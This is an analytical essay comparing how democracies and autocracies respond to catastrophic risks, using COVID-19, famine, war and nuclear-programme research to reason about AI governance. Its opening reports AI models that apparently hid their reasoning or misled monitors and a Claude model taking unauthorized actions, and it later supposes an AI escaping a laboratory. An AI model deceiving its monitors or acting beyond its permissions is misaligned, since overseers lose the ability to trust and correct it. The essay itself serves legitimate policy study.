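In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI warned about models far more powerful than anything the companies had released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The most advanced internal models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it.

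Readers could not check any of this, because the sources were anonymous and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The claims are still credible because people in charge had expressed similar worries in public. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

SB 53 would not have protected these sources for talking to a journalist, whatever their jobs were. Anthropic's shares had also begun trading five days earlier, so an employee who criticized the company by name could have reduced the value of colleagues' savings. The listing did give employees some protection, because US securities law covers those at public companies who report that investors have been misled. That would help someone whose employer had lied about its safety problems, but not if the employer had described the danger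 accurately and continued its work anyway.

The immediate response came from the companies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

### Whether anyone acts

The main objection to relying on such disclosure is that it is of little use if nobody responds. Congress heard AI companies' own warnings in September and passed no law. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused or slowed some of their work, but neither was stopping, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted.

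Having too many warnings can also make each one easier to ignore. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Officials who read about all of them would struggle to pick out the few that mattered.

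News stories compete for attention. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide and found that the US government was less likely to send relief when other stories, such as the Olympic Games, crowded a disaster out of the news. The Olympics do not change how much help victims need, so the coverage itself must have influenced the decision. This means that publicity can make a government act, but also that a warning about an AI danger may have less effect in a busy news week.

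Studies of famine support the same conclusion. Amartya Sen argues that functioning democracies with a free press, including India, avoid famine, partly because newspapers tell the government what is happening and make inaction embarrassing. He cites British-ruled Bengal, where officials played down the famine of 1943. *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of starving people in August and attacked the government's silence in October. Relief expanded soon afterwards, although hundreds of thousands of people had already died. Sen's rule may have exceptions, since people starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005.

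Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested the idea in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), which compared how sixteen Indian states responded to crop failures and floods between 1958 and 1992. All had elections and broadly the same press laws, but people in some states read many more newspapers. A 1% increase in circulation was associated with increases of 2.4% in public food distribution and 5.5% in spending on disaster relief. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the effect, probably because they covered local problems and reached the voters who suffered from them. States with many readers may differ in other ways that make their governments more responsive, though Besley and Burgess controlled for several of these, including income.

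AI dangers are most like hunger, which is visible and whose victims vote, after an incident has harmed someone. This is also when warnings had the most effect in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic audited its evaluations, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, and California sued. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Researchers can sometimes get a response when no one has been harmed. In June, a report on Fable by Amazon researchers led to an export order within days.

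So warnings do produce action, but often from companies, state officials or the executive rather than the legislature. Some of that action is fragile. OpenAI paused by its own decision and can resume when it chooses. Bonta's lawsuit could bind the company for longer, because it asks a judge to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The fines matter less. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two defendants, the maximum of $2,500 per violation would come to $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's claim that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the spokesperson is right, an order against OpenAI alone would leave most of the danger in place.

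The objection is stronger for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The employees who spoke in November were predicting that future models would deceive the people who test them, and they could not point to a victim. Legislators could make such warnings harder to ignore by deciding in advance what response they require. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. A law could require these investigations and let the investigators, instead of the company, choose their scope.

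## COVID-19 as a test of regime type

In early 2020 almost every government in the world had to deal with the same new virus. No other modern danger has tested so many regimes at once or left such detailed records. Most governments published daily counts of cases and deaths, and researchers at Oxford University recorded when each country closed its schools, workplaces and borders.

Research on epidemics in general favours democracies. *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021) estimated that democracy lowers epidemic deaths by about 70%, other things being equal. But by April 2020 thousands were dying of COVID-19 every day in Europe and the United States, while China reported hardly any new deaths. Many observers concluded that authoritarian governments were better at handling epidemics.

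### Three ways to count deaths

Reported deaths are those that a government attributes to COVID-19. Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected in normal times. Suppose a country normally has 80,000 deaths a year. In a pandemic year it has 95,000, and its government attributes 5,000 of them to COVID-19. Its excess mortality is 15,000, which is 10,000 more than its reported deaths.

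Excess mortality is a better measure of the pandemic's death toll than reported deaths, which include only those a government acknowledges. It also captures people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. Researchers can look for concealment by comparing the two figures, but a gap between them can have innocent causes. A country with few tests will miss many COVID-19 deaths even if its officials are honest. The gap can also be too small, because lockdowns nearly eliminated influenza and so prevented some deaths that would have happened in a normal year. This is one reason New Zealand and Norway had negative excess mortality for part of the pandemic.

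Excess mortality is also hard to calculate without a good register of deaths. About a third of countries register fewer than 90% of deaths, according to figures cited in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022). Researchers have to estimate the total for these countries with statistical models.

### The apparent advantage of autocracies

In *Political regimes and deaths in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki (2022) compared reported deaths in 106 countries during the first 100 days. After allowing for differences in exposure to the virus, they estimated that democracies had 71% more deaths per person than autocracies. Democracies imposed looser restrictions. Similar restrictions also prevented fewer deaths in democracies than in autocracies, possibly because democratic governments introduced them later and more people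 disobeyed them.

Autocracies might have hidden more deaths than democracies. Cepaluni and colleagues tested this by controlling for government transparency, the quality of death registers and testing capacity. Their result hardly changed, and a follow-up study found the same advantage for autocracies up to September 2020. However, these controls measure how transparent and competent a government is in general, and a government that registers every death can still instruct doctors to record COVID-19 deaths as pneumonia.

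In *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) looked for concealed deaths by comparing monthly reported COVID-19 deaths with excess mortality from March 2020 to December 2021. They studied 93 countries that published their total deaths, and controlled for income, age, vaccination, reported infections, the strictness of restrictions and government effectiveness. Moving from the bottom to the top of V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index was associated with 4.5 more reported deaths per 100,000 people each month, but 10.7 fewer excess deaths. The evidence for each of these differences is fairly weak, but the evidence that autocracies had a larger gap between the two measures is much stronger.

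Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia were among the countries that contributed most to this result. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before mid-August 2021. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths, which made its COVID-19 figures much harder to check.

Neumayer and Plümper control for infections, which is questionable because preventing infections is a large part of what a government does in an epidemic. Their comparison therefore leaves out much of a government's success. Autocracies may also have deliberately underreported infections, which would make their excess deaths look unusually high for the number of cases they reported. The larger gap between excess and reported deaths in autocracies still suggests concealment, but the estimate of how well each regime protected its people is less reliable.

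Knutsen and Kolvani compared up to 175 countries using *The Economist*'s estimates of excess mortality to September 2021. On average, the more democratic countries reported 116 deaths per 100,000 people and the more autocratic ones 39. But democracies left about 51 deaths per 100,000 unreported, and autocracies about 152. Adding these gives roughly 167 for democracies and 191 for autocracies, so the apparent advantage of autocracies disappears.

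Daily counts provide another test, because real deaths fluctuate from day to day and invented figures are often too smooth. In data from around 200 states, counts from autocracies were smoother than expected and had more irregular patterns of digits. These differences remained after allowing for weak health systems and statistical offices. Incompetence alone would not easily explain them, though they do not prove that any particular government lied.

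### Why studies of excess mortality disagree

Once researchers turned to excess mortality, few found that autocracies had done better. Some found that democracies had done better, and others found no significant difference. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jain, Clarke and Beaney, 2022) found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries after controlling for age, sex, income and health coverage. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found the same for 2020, before most countries had vaccines. But *The politics of COVID-19* (Landman and Smallman-Raynor, 2023) found no significant link between excess mortality and any of five V-Dem democracy indices.

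| Study | Countries | Period | Excess deaths in more democratic countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 78 | January 2020 to September 2021 | About 22 fewer per 100,000 for each tenth of the democracy scale |
| Martín-Martín and colleagues | 80 | 2020 | About 22 fewer per 100,000 for each tenth of the scale |
| Neumayer and Plümper, published death totals | 93 | March 2020 to December 2021 | Fewer, but weak evidence |
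| Neumayer and Plümper, with modelled totals | 158 | March 2020 to December 2021 | No clear difference |
| Landman and Smallman-Raynor | 155 | January 2020 to December 2021 | No clear difference |
| Knutsen and Kolvani | Up to 175 | To September 2021 | No clear difference overall |

Democracies look best in the smallest samples, which leave out most poor autocracies because those countries lack good death registers. Jain and colleagues' sample of 78 countries included only 6 closed autocracies, and Martín-Martín and colleagues' sample of 80 included only 10 authoritarian countries. The autocracies included are often former Soviet states with fairly old populations. Many of those left out are African countries with populations so young that COVID-19 would probably have killed fewer people there under any government. The small samples may therefore exaggerate how badly autocracies did.

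The larger samples include these countries but rely on modelled deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) used reported COVID-19 deaths to help predict the total, so its estimates may be too low for countries whose governments hid deaths. *The Economist*'s model included V-Dem's democracy scores among its 121 predictors, which is a problem for researchers who use its estimates to test whether democracy affects deaths. More complete data would settle the disagreement better than more sophisticated statistics, but nobody can now register the deaths that went unrecorded.

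The choice of democracy index matters too. Martín-Martín and colleagues used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which also measures how well a government functions, so some of the advantage they attribute to democracy may be due to state capacity.

### Trust, state capacity and geography

Researchers have found other factors that predict COVID-19 deaths at least as well as regime type. Dionne, KC and colleagues (2020), in *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, linked reported deaths to government effectiveness, trust, corruption and ethnic divisions. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Political and social correlates of Covid-19 mortality* (2020), they found that state capacity mattered more than government responsiveness to the public. They wrote in June 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached some countries, and warned that the patterns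 might change.

The finding about state capacity has held up fairly well. In Knutsen and Kolvani's data, moving from the least to the most impartial civil service was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. Democracy seemed to help only in countries with reasonably capable states, at about the level of Mexico or Poland or higher. In the weakest states, it may even have been associated with more deaths. Capacity made little clear difference in the most autocratic countries. Knutsen and Kolvani argue that a capable state gives leaders the means to save lives, while elections and open debate give them more reason to.

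Trust affects whether people cooperate. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another. They estimated that the world might have had 40% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted one another at least as much as people in Denmark do. That figure assumes that trust caused the difference, which is uncertain because people may trust one another more in countries that are already well run.

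Repression worked poorly as a substitute for public trust. Knutsen and Kolvani cite research by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, which found that governments did not reduce deaths by enforcing quarantine violently or jailing journalists. These measures violated democratic standards without saving lives, which might have justified them.

Geography may explain some of the success of democracies. *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, a study of 163 countries in 2020 and 2021, found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries after controlling for income, population and preparedness. However, the link was strong only among 29 islands and was not statistically significant elsewhere. Islands can more easily control who enters, and well-run democracies may be better at using that advantage. The study's seven personalist autocracies had 229 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared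 with 160 in all other countries, but this difference might be due to chance when islands are excluded.

The goal a government chose also mattered. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) identified five countries that clearly tried to eliminate the virus instead of just slowing it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. They had slightly fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while the other 188 countries averaged 167 excess deaths per 100,000 people. Three of the five were liberal democracies and two were autocracies. Four were islands, and five countries are too few to separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of being an island. But they show that both democracies and autocracies could use this strategy successfully, at least for two years.

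### How China lost the first weeks

China had already learned from SARS, which killed almost 800 people worldwide, how dangerous concealing an epidemic could be. The first cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but officials did not tell the WHO until February 2003. In April, Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. The Party then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and China set up its system for reporting outbreaks directly to the capital.

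The new system could not overcome the old incentives. On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran an emergency department in Wuhan, shared a laboratory report that mentioned a SARS-like virus. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, passed the warning to former classmates in a private chat. Wuhan's health authority announced a cluster of pneumonia cases the next day. But on 3 January 2020 police made Li sign a statement saying he had spread false information, and state media publicized the punishment of eight people for spreading rumours.

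Wuhan reported no new cases for much of the first half of January, while the city and province held their annual political meetings. A laboratory in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed it for "rectification" the next day. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials privately that the situation was serious. The government did not tell the public until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Senior national officials therefore knew of the danger at least six days before the public was told, so local officials were not the only ones to blame.

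The authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January, after about five million people had left the city. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2020) that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its restrictions one week earlier, and 95% fewer if three weeks earlier. These estimates are for earlier restrictions, not earlier warnings alone. An open government might have published Li's warning and still hesitated to close a city of 11 million people.

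Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. Many people in China were openly angry, and in March investigators from Beijing concluded that the reprimand had been improper. The police withdrew it and apologized to his family, but doctors did not gain a lasting right to warn the public.

### Containment in 2020 and 2021

Once the leadership decided to act, it acted forcefully. Local authorities confined tens of millions of people to their homes and built a hospital in Wuhan in under two weeks. Later, travellers from abroad had to spend two weeks in a quarantine facility and a third week at home. Workers at airports and quarantine hotels lived in closed "bubbles" to keep them from infecting their neighbours. Apart from these controls and the lockdowns that followed each outbreak, most people in China lived fairly normally for much of 2020 and 2021.

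Officials undercounted deaths in Wuhan. In April 2020 they added 1,290 to the city's total, raising it by half, and Knutsen and Kolvani cite estimates that the true number was up to three times the official one. But death registers indicate that China did contain the virus. Jiangmei Liu and colleagues (*The BMJ*, 2021) used them to compare mortality in the first three months of 2020 with the same months of 2019. It was 56% higher in Wuhan and slightly lower in the rest of China. A large hidden epidemic outside Wuhan would have shown up in the registers, unless officials had falsified them.

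Landman and Smallman-Raynor list the deaths each country had reported by June 2022. The table gives V-Dem's classifications from early in the pandemic.

| Country | Regime | Reported deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 1 |
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | 23 |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 25 |
| New Zealand | Liberal democracy | 27 |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 47 |
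| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 259 |
| Britain | Liberal democracy | 267 |
| United States | Liberal democracy | 306 |

Russia, Britain and the United States have similar figures in the table, as do Taiwan, Singapore and New Zealand. Regime type alone would have been a poor guide to which countries did well. Russia's true figure was probably much higher than the one in the table, so the real gap between Russia and Britain was probably larger.

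### The exit in December 2022

China's strategy became harder to sustain in 2022, when the far more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai's 25 million people spent much of the spring in lockdown. China needed to vaccinate its old people before it could reopen safely. In March, Hong Kong had one of the world's highest COVID-19 death rates, and most of the people who died were elderly and unvaccinated.

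In *Nature Medicine* in May 2022, Jun Cai and colleagues at Fudan University and elsewhere warned that about 1.55 million people would die in China if the government let Omicron spread at the existing level of vaccination. They also estimated that vaccines and antiviral drugs could prevent most of these deaths. Despite having access to this forecast, the government put far more effort into mass testing than into vaccinating the elderly. It also never approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for general use, though these were better at preventing infection. By late November, only 40% of people over 80 had received a booster.

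Protests broke out in several cities that month, after a fire in a locked-down part of Urumqi killed ten people. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions, in winter and only about a week after announcing a new campaign to vaccinate the elderly. Infections were already spreading fast, so the government might not have been able to contain the virus for much longer. But it could have avoided such an abrupt exit, because it had had more than a year to prepare.

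Officials then made the deaths hard to count. In December they said they would count only people who died of pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus, which excluded many who died of heart disease after catching it. By early February 2023 they had reported about 83,000 deaths in hospital, which left out everyone who died at home.

Researchers outside the government reached much higher figures. Zhanwei Du and colleagues (2023) modeled how the virus spread and how often it killed, and estimated 1.41 million deaths between December and February. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) counted obituaries of current and retired staff at three Chinese universities, then used internet searches for funeral-related words to extend the pattern to the rest of the country. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December and January alone, with a plausible range of 0.7 to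 4.4 million. University staff are wealthier than most Chinese people, and searches track deaths less reliably than death certificates do.

In 2023, Zhejiang province also published figures showing about 70% more cremations in the first quarter than a year earlier, but they soon disappeared from its website. All these methods point to a death toll many times the official one, though none can establish it precisely.

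The central estimates equal roughly 100 to 133 deaths per 100,000 people. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* puts excess deaths by December 2022 at 66 per 100,000 in Australia and more than 250 in both Britain and the United States. China therefore probably had a far lower death rate than Britain or the United States, even after its disastrous exit. But its rate was probably higher than that of Australia, which had also kept the virus out and then reopened after vaccinating most of its population.

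### How democracies differed

Taiwan benefited from the warning that Wuhan's police had tried to suppress. Early on 31 December 2019, Lo Yi-chun, an official at Taiwan's disease control agency, read a post on an internet forum that included screenshots of Li's messages. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan the same day. It had also built up its public health system after suffering badly from SARS. In 2020 it contained the virus without a national lockdown.

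South Korea had learned from a more recent failure, its response to a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where people had caught it. After public criticism, legislators required officials to disclose such information and gave them the power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. South Korea approved its first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when it had fewer than 20 known cases. Defenders of democracy expect this kind of correction, but it came only after an epidemic that killed 38 people.

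New Zealand locked down in late March 2020, before anyone there had died of the virus. It gave up on elimination in October 2021, when the Delta variant proved too hard to stop, and tied the easing of restrictions to vaccination targets. China could have done the same a year later, with more information.

Britain and the United States had freer media than China and plenty of warning by late January, yet they lost most of the next two months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention distributed faulty tests. In Seattle, the researcher Helen Chu and her colleagues tested samples from a flu study without permission and found the virus, and officials told them to stop testing. President Trump admitted privately to the journalist Bob Woodward that he was playing down the danger. Britain locked down on 23 March 2020, and its public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier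 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020.

The officials in charge had heard the warning but did not believe that the danger justified such drastic action. Veto players were not the main cause of these failures, since Britain's government had a large majority and could have acted earlier, and many American governors had emergency powers of their own. Both countries did better later, when they helped to develop highly effective vaccines within a year and started using them in December 2020, though mistrust kept many Americans from getting vaccinated.

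### What carries over to AI

The pandemic is most relevant to an AI catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen. Boyd and colleagues warn that AI may make such pathogens easier to create. If someone released one, governments would again need tests, quarantine, vaccines and public cooperation. A country that handled COVID-19 well would probably have an advantage, but a pathogen that spread faster or killed more people would leave less time to recover from a slow start.

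COVID-19 is a looser comparison for loss of control and other AI dangers because its harm was visible. Governments could lie about the number of deaths, but researchers could check death registers, obituaries and crematoria. There is no measure like excess mortality for AI incidents that have not yet hurt anyone. Since autocracies concealed more even when outsiders could partly check their figures, they might conceal a dangerous AI incident more successfully. So might a company in a democracy, as the dispute over OpenAI's undisclosed incidents suggests.

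Feedback was also quick. Most people who died of COVID-19 died within a few weeks of infection, so a government that relaxed its restrictions too early soon saw the results. Elections, courts and newspapers could then push it to change course. A government that weakens its AI safeguards might see nothing go wrong for years and take this as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. Democracies would then have little evidence for correcting the mistake, which would greatly weaken one of their main advantages.

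When COVID-19 arrived, governments already knew that keeping infected people away from others works against almost any contagious disease, and the main disputes were about how much isolation was justified. An authority that can impose a known remedy everywhere has a clear advantage. But researchers do not yet know how to make a very powerful AI system reliably safe, so a central authority might impose the wrong technical standard on every laboratory. That objection does not apply to halting the most dangerous training runs, a simpler remedy that China could probably enforce well.

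Finally, countries could recover from bad decisions during the pandemic. Britain and the United States did badly in the spring of 2020 but still had time to develop vaccines. An AI catastrophe might not allow a second attempt, so the first weeks of the pandemic are a better guide than the two-year totals. Neither democracies nor autocracies did consistently well in those weeks. China suppressed news of the outbreak, and Britain and the United States were slow to act on the news they received. Taiwan and South Korea responded quickly, but both had recently been through a similar epidemic, and no country has comparable experience of losing control of AI.

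State capacity should matter for AI too, though in a different form. Lockdowns depended on the cooperation of millions of people, whereas a halt to frontier training would need the compliance of only a few companies. Public trust would therefore matter less than having inspectors who understand the models, and a country with an excellent health ministry may have no such inspectors.

New Zealand could also protect itself by closing its border, whatever other countries did. It would have no similar defence against an AI system that escaped from a laboratory abroad and spread over the internet. The success of island democracies against COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence of how safe one careful country would be from AI if others were careless.

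Governments also have much more reason to tolerate risky AI than they had to tolerate the virus, because AI, unlike the virus, could make their countries richer or their armies stronger.

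## How leaders' incentives and appetite for risk differ

Risky AI is tempting because it could bring wealth and military power, but these would benefit some people more than others, while a catastrophe could harm everyone. A leader who needs only a few supporters can stay in office by pleasing those who gain most. If nobody can remove the leader, he or she has to please hardly anyone, so how cautious the country is depends largely on one person's character.

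### Whom a leader has to please

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, which explains policies by what leaders must do to stay in power. The selectorate (size S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (size W) is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a small group of powerful officials.

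Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for their supporters, such as state contracts. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader could spend all of a $1,000 budget on a public good worth $20 to each person. The fewer supporters there are to share the $1,000, the more likely they are to prefer the money.

| Supporters the leader needs (W) | Private reward for each | Value of the public good to each | What supporters prefer |
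|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $20 | Private reward |
| 50 | $20 | $20 | Either |
| 100 | $10 | $20 | Public good |

The size of the selectorate affects how loyal a ruler's supporters are. Suppose a ruler needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. A challenger can promise one of them more money, but after winning he can choose his own coalition from all 1,000, so the defector would have only a 1% chance of a place in it. If the ruler needed 500 supporters, the chance would be 50%. Rulers who need few supporters from a large selectorate therefore have loyal supporters, and can survive policies that would ruin an elected leader.

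AI safety is largely a public good, so the theory implies that leaders with small coalitions will neglect it. But their supporters cannot escape a global catastrophe, so they might give up some of their rewards to prevent one. Their willingness to do so depends largely on whether they profit from AI. An official whose family earns millions from data centres may accept a 1% risk of disaster that most citizens would refuse, while a ruler whose supporters live off oil or land could restrict AI without reducing their income.

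The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than it first appeared. In 2003 the theory's creators published a book with data on dozens of outcomes, including public health and economic growth. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's method had the same effect as omitting democracy from the analysis. When they corrected this, 33 of 70 estimated effects of coalition size either lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times too high. These corrections make it hard to separate the effect of a large coalition from the other effects of democracy, but they don't settle whether the theory is right, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a new measure from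 V-Dem data.

### Leaders whom nobody can refuse

The way leaders reach power in personalist regimes can favor risk-takers. A leader who has eliminated every rival has usually taken great risks and succeeded. Saddam Hussein had senior colleagues executed within weeks of becoming Iraq's president in 1979. A party that chooses its leader by committee is more likely to pass over someone like that.

Personalist leaders hear few objections. They often give important posts to relatives or to people too weak to threaten them, and neither group is likely to tell a leader that his plan is reckless. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) describes such leaders as facing fewer constraints than others when they pursue nuclear weapons.

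A gamble can be rational for leaders who may be killed if they lose office. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100, a safe retirement at 60 and death at 0. A cautious policy gives him a 50% chance of staying in office. A reckless policy gives him a 60% chance of staying, a 30% chance of losing office and a 10% chance of dying in a national disaster. In a system where he can retire safely, the cautious policy is worth 80 to him and the reckless one 78, so he would choose caution. In a system where losing office means death, they are worth 50 and 60, so he would choose the reckless policy.

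The political scientist Jessica Weeks tested whether these differences affect war. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, divide autocracies by whether other elites can remove the leader and whether the leader is a civilian or a military officer. The table compares her four types with democracies, using results from *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the 2014 book. Military disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting.

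| Type | Leader | Can elites remove the leader? | Starts military disputes | Loses wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian | Yes | About as often as democracies | About as often |
| Junta | Officer | Yes | More often | No clear difference |
| Boss | Civilian | No | More often | More often |
| Strongman | Officer | No | More often | More often |

Unconstrained leaders were also far more likely to keep office after a defeat, so they had less reason to avoid one. Saddam lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years, while Argentina's junta removed its president, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982.

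Reviewers raised some doubts about the explanation. Downes pointed out that a civilian leader may fear a coup by his own army, which could make him more aggressive. Weisiger suggested that something else, such as communist ideology, might explain part of the pattern.

Constraints can also come too late. Weeks classes the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev as a machine, but in 1962 he secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba with his colleagues' approval. They removed him two years later, partly for recklessness. The threat of removal did not prevent the gamble, and removing him would have been useless if the gamble had led to nuclear war. An AI catastrophe would present the same problem, so colleagues who can block a leader's decision in advance are more valuable than those who can only punish him afterwards.

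### Wanting the bomb and building it

Earlier studies had found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks suspected that grouping all autocracies together had hidden a difference among them. They measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favour. By this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, but Khrushchev was not.

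An earlier draft, *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), compares regimes using two data sets on nuclear programmes. In one, personalist regimes were seeking nuclear weapons in 5.4% of the years they existed, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. In the other, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. *Making it Personal* estimates that personalist regimes had about five to six times the odds of seeking nuclear weapons, after controlling for the number of neighbouring states, military resources and income, and excluding countries with very small economies.

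Slow programmes could have inflated this result, because a country that takes thirty years to build a bomb contributes thirty years of pursuit. Way and Weeks therefore also counted the years after a country had succeeded, which adds many years for other regimes. The link still held, as it did when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

Their main explanation is that nuclear weapons protect the ruler as well as the country. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost power and their lives. A ruler who concluded that ending the programmes led to their downfall would be reluctant to give up any technology that might keep him in office, which could include powerful AI.

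Personalist rulers have been much less successful at building nuclear weapons. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012), all seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average, and Iran's was unresolved. The later projects did worse even though the technology was older and better understood by then.

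Hymans blames failed nuclear weapons projects on poor management. Building a bomb requires many scientists and engineers to do careful work for years, and they do it best when political leaders respect their professional judgment. In states with weak institutions, leaders interfere, set impossible deadlines or promote loyal people over competent ones. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* adds that such rulers weaken the state to protect themselves, and then lack the officials to plan and review a complex project.

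In a review in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, may have made later projects harder. Personalist rule also does not always mean a weak state. Stalin dominated the Soviet Union, but the country had a large and capable bureaucracy and tested a bomb four years after starting its project.

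Incompetence made the world somewhat safer from nuclear weapons, because badly managed programs could fail to produce a bomb. It may not do the same for AI. A badly managed laboratory could still produce a dangerously capable system, especially if it starts from an open-weight model and skips the safety work. A ruler who ignores his engineers may therefore lose control of an AI even if it is not the most advanced in the world.

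### Why variance matters more than the average

Leaders differ within each regime type, and those differences have more effect in autocracies. The best evidence comes from *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005), which studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell whether a new leader caused any later change. These deaths avoid that problem because they happen at more or less random times.

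Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before and after each leader's death and found that it changed by more than was normal for those countries. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The estimate was 2.1 points for autocrats, and they detected no effect for democratic leaders. Among autocracies, the effect was especially strong in those without political parties and absent in those with them, which suggests that institutions limit what one person can change.

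After a leader died, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise. The average change was close to zero, so comparing only averages would have suggested that leaders did not matter. In China, growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards, though his death was not the only cause. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but they could easily have missed one because wars are so rare.

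The risk of catastrophe depends far more on the most reckless leaders than on the typical one. Suppose that leaders' appetite for risk follows a bell curve, and that only a leader at least three standard deviations above the democratic average would cause a disaster. About 0.13% of democratic leaders would be that reckless. If autocrats have the same average but a spread 1.5 times as wide, which is roughly the ratio Knutsen found for economic growth, about 2.3% of them would be, or 17 times the democratic share.

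Autocrats could be more cautious than democratic leaders on average and still be more dangerous. If their average appetite for risk were half a standard deviation lower, about 1% would still be reckless enough to cause a catastrophe, seven times the share among democratic leaders. To bring the risk down to the democratic level, the average autocrat would have to be more cautious than 93% of democratic leaders. A good ruler can make up for poor economic growth under a bad one, but not for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

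Greater variance among leaders would be an advantage if typical leaders' policies led to disaster. Suppose competition pushes every typical government to build AI that it can't control, and only a leader three standard deviations more cautious than the democratic average would stop. By the same arithmetic, an autocracy would be 17 times as likely to have such a leader. The case against personalist rule is therefore strongest if normal policy is fairly safe, and many AI researchers doubt that it is.

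But a country could not count on finding such a ruler. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to measure individual leaders' effects on growth and found that few were statistically significant. If economists struggle to identify good leaders from decades of growth data, a party committee is unlikely to know in advance who would handle AI well. One exceptionally cautious ruler would also have little effect if other countries kept building advanced AI.

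### The case for the secure autocrat

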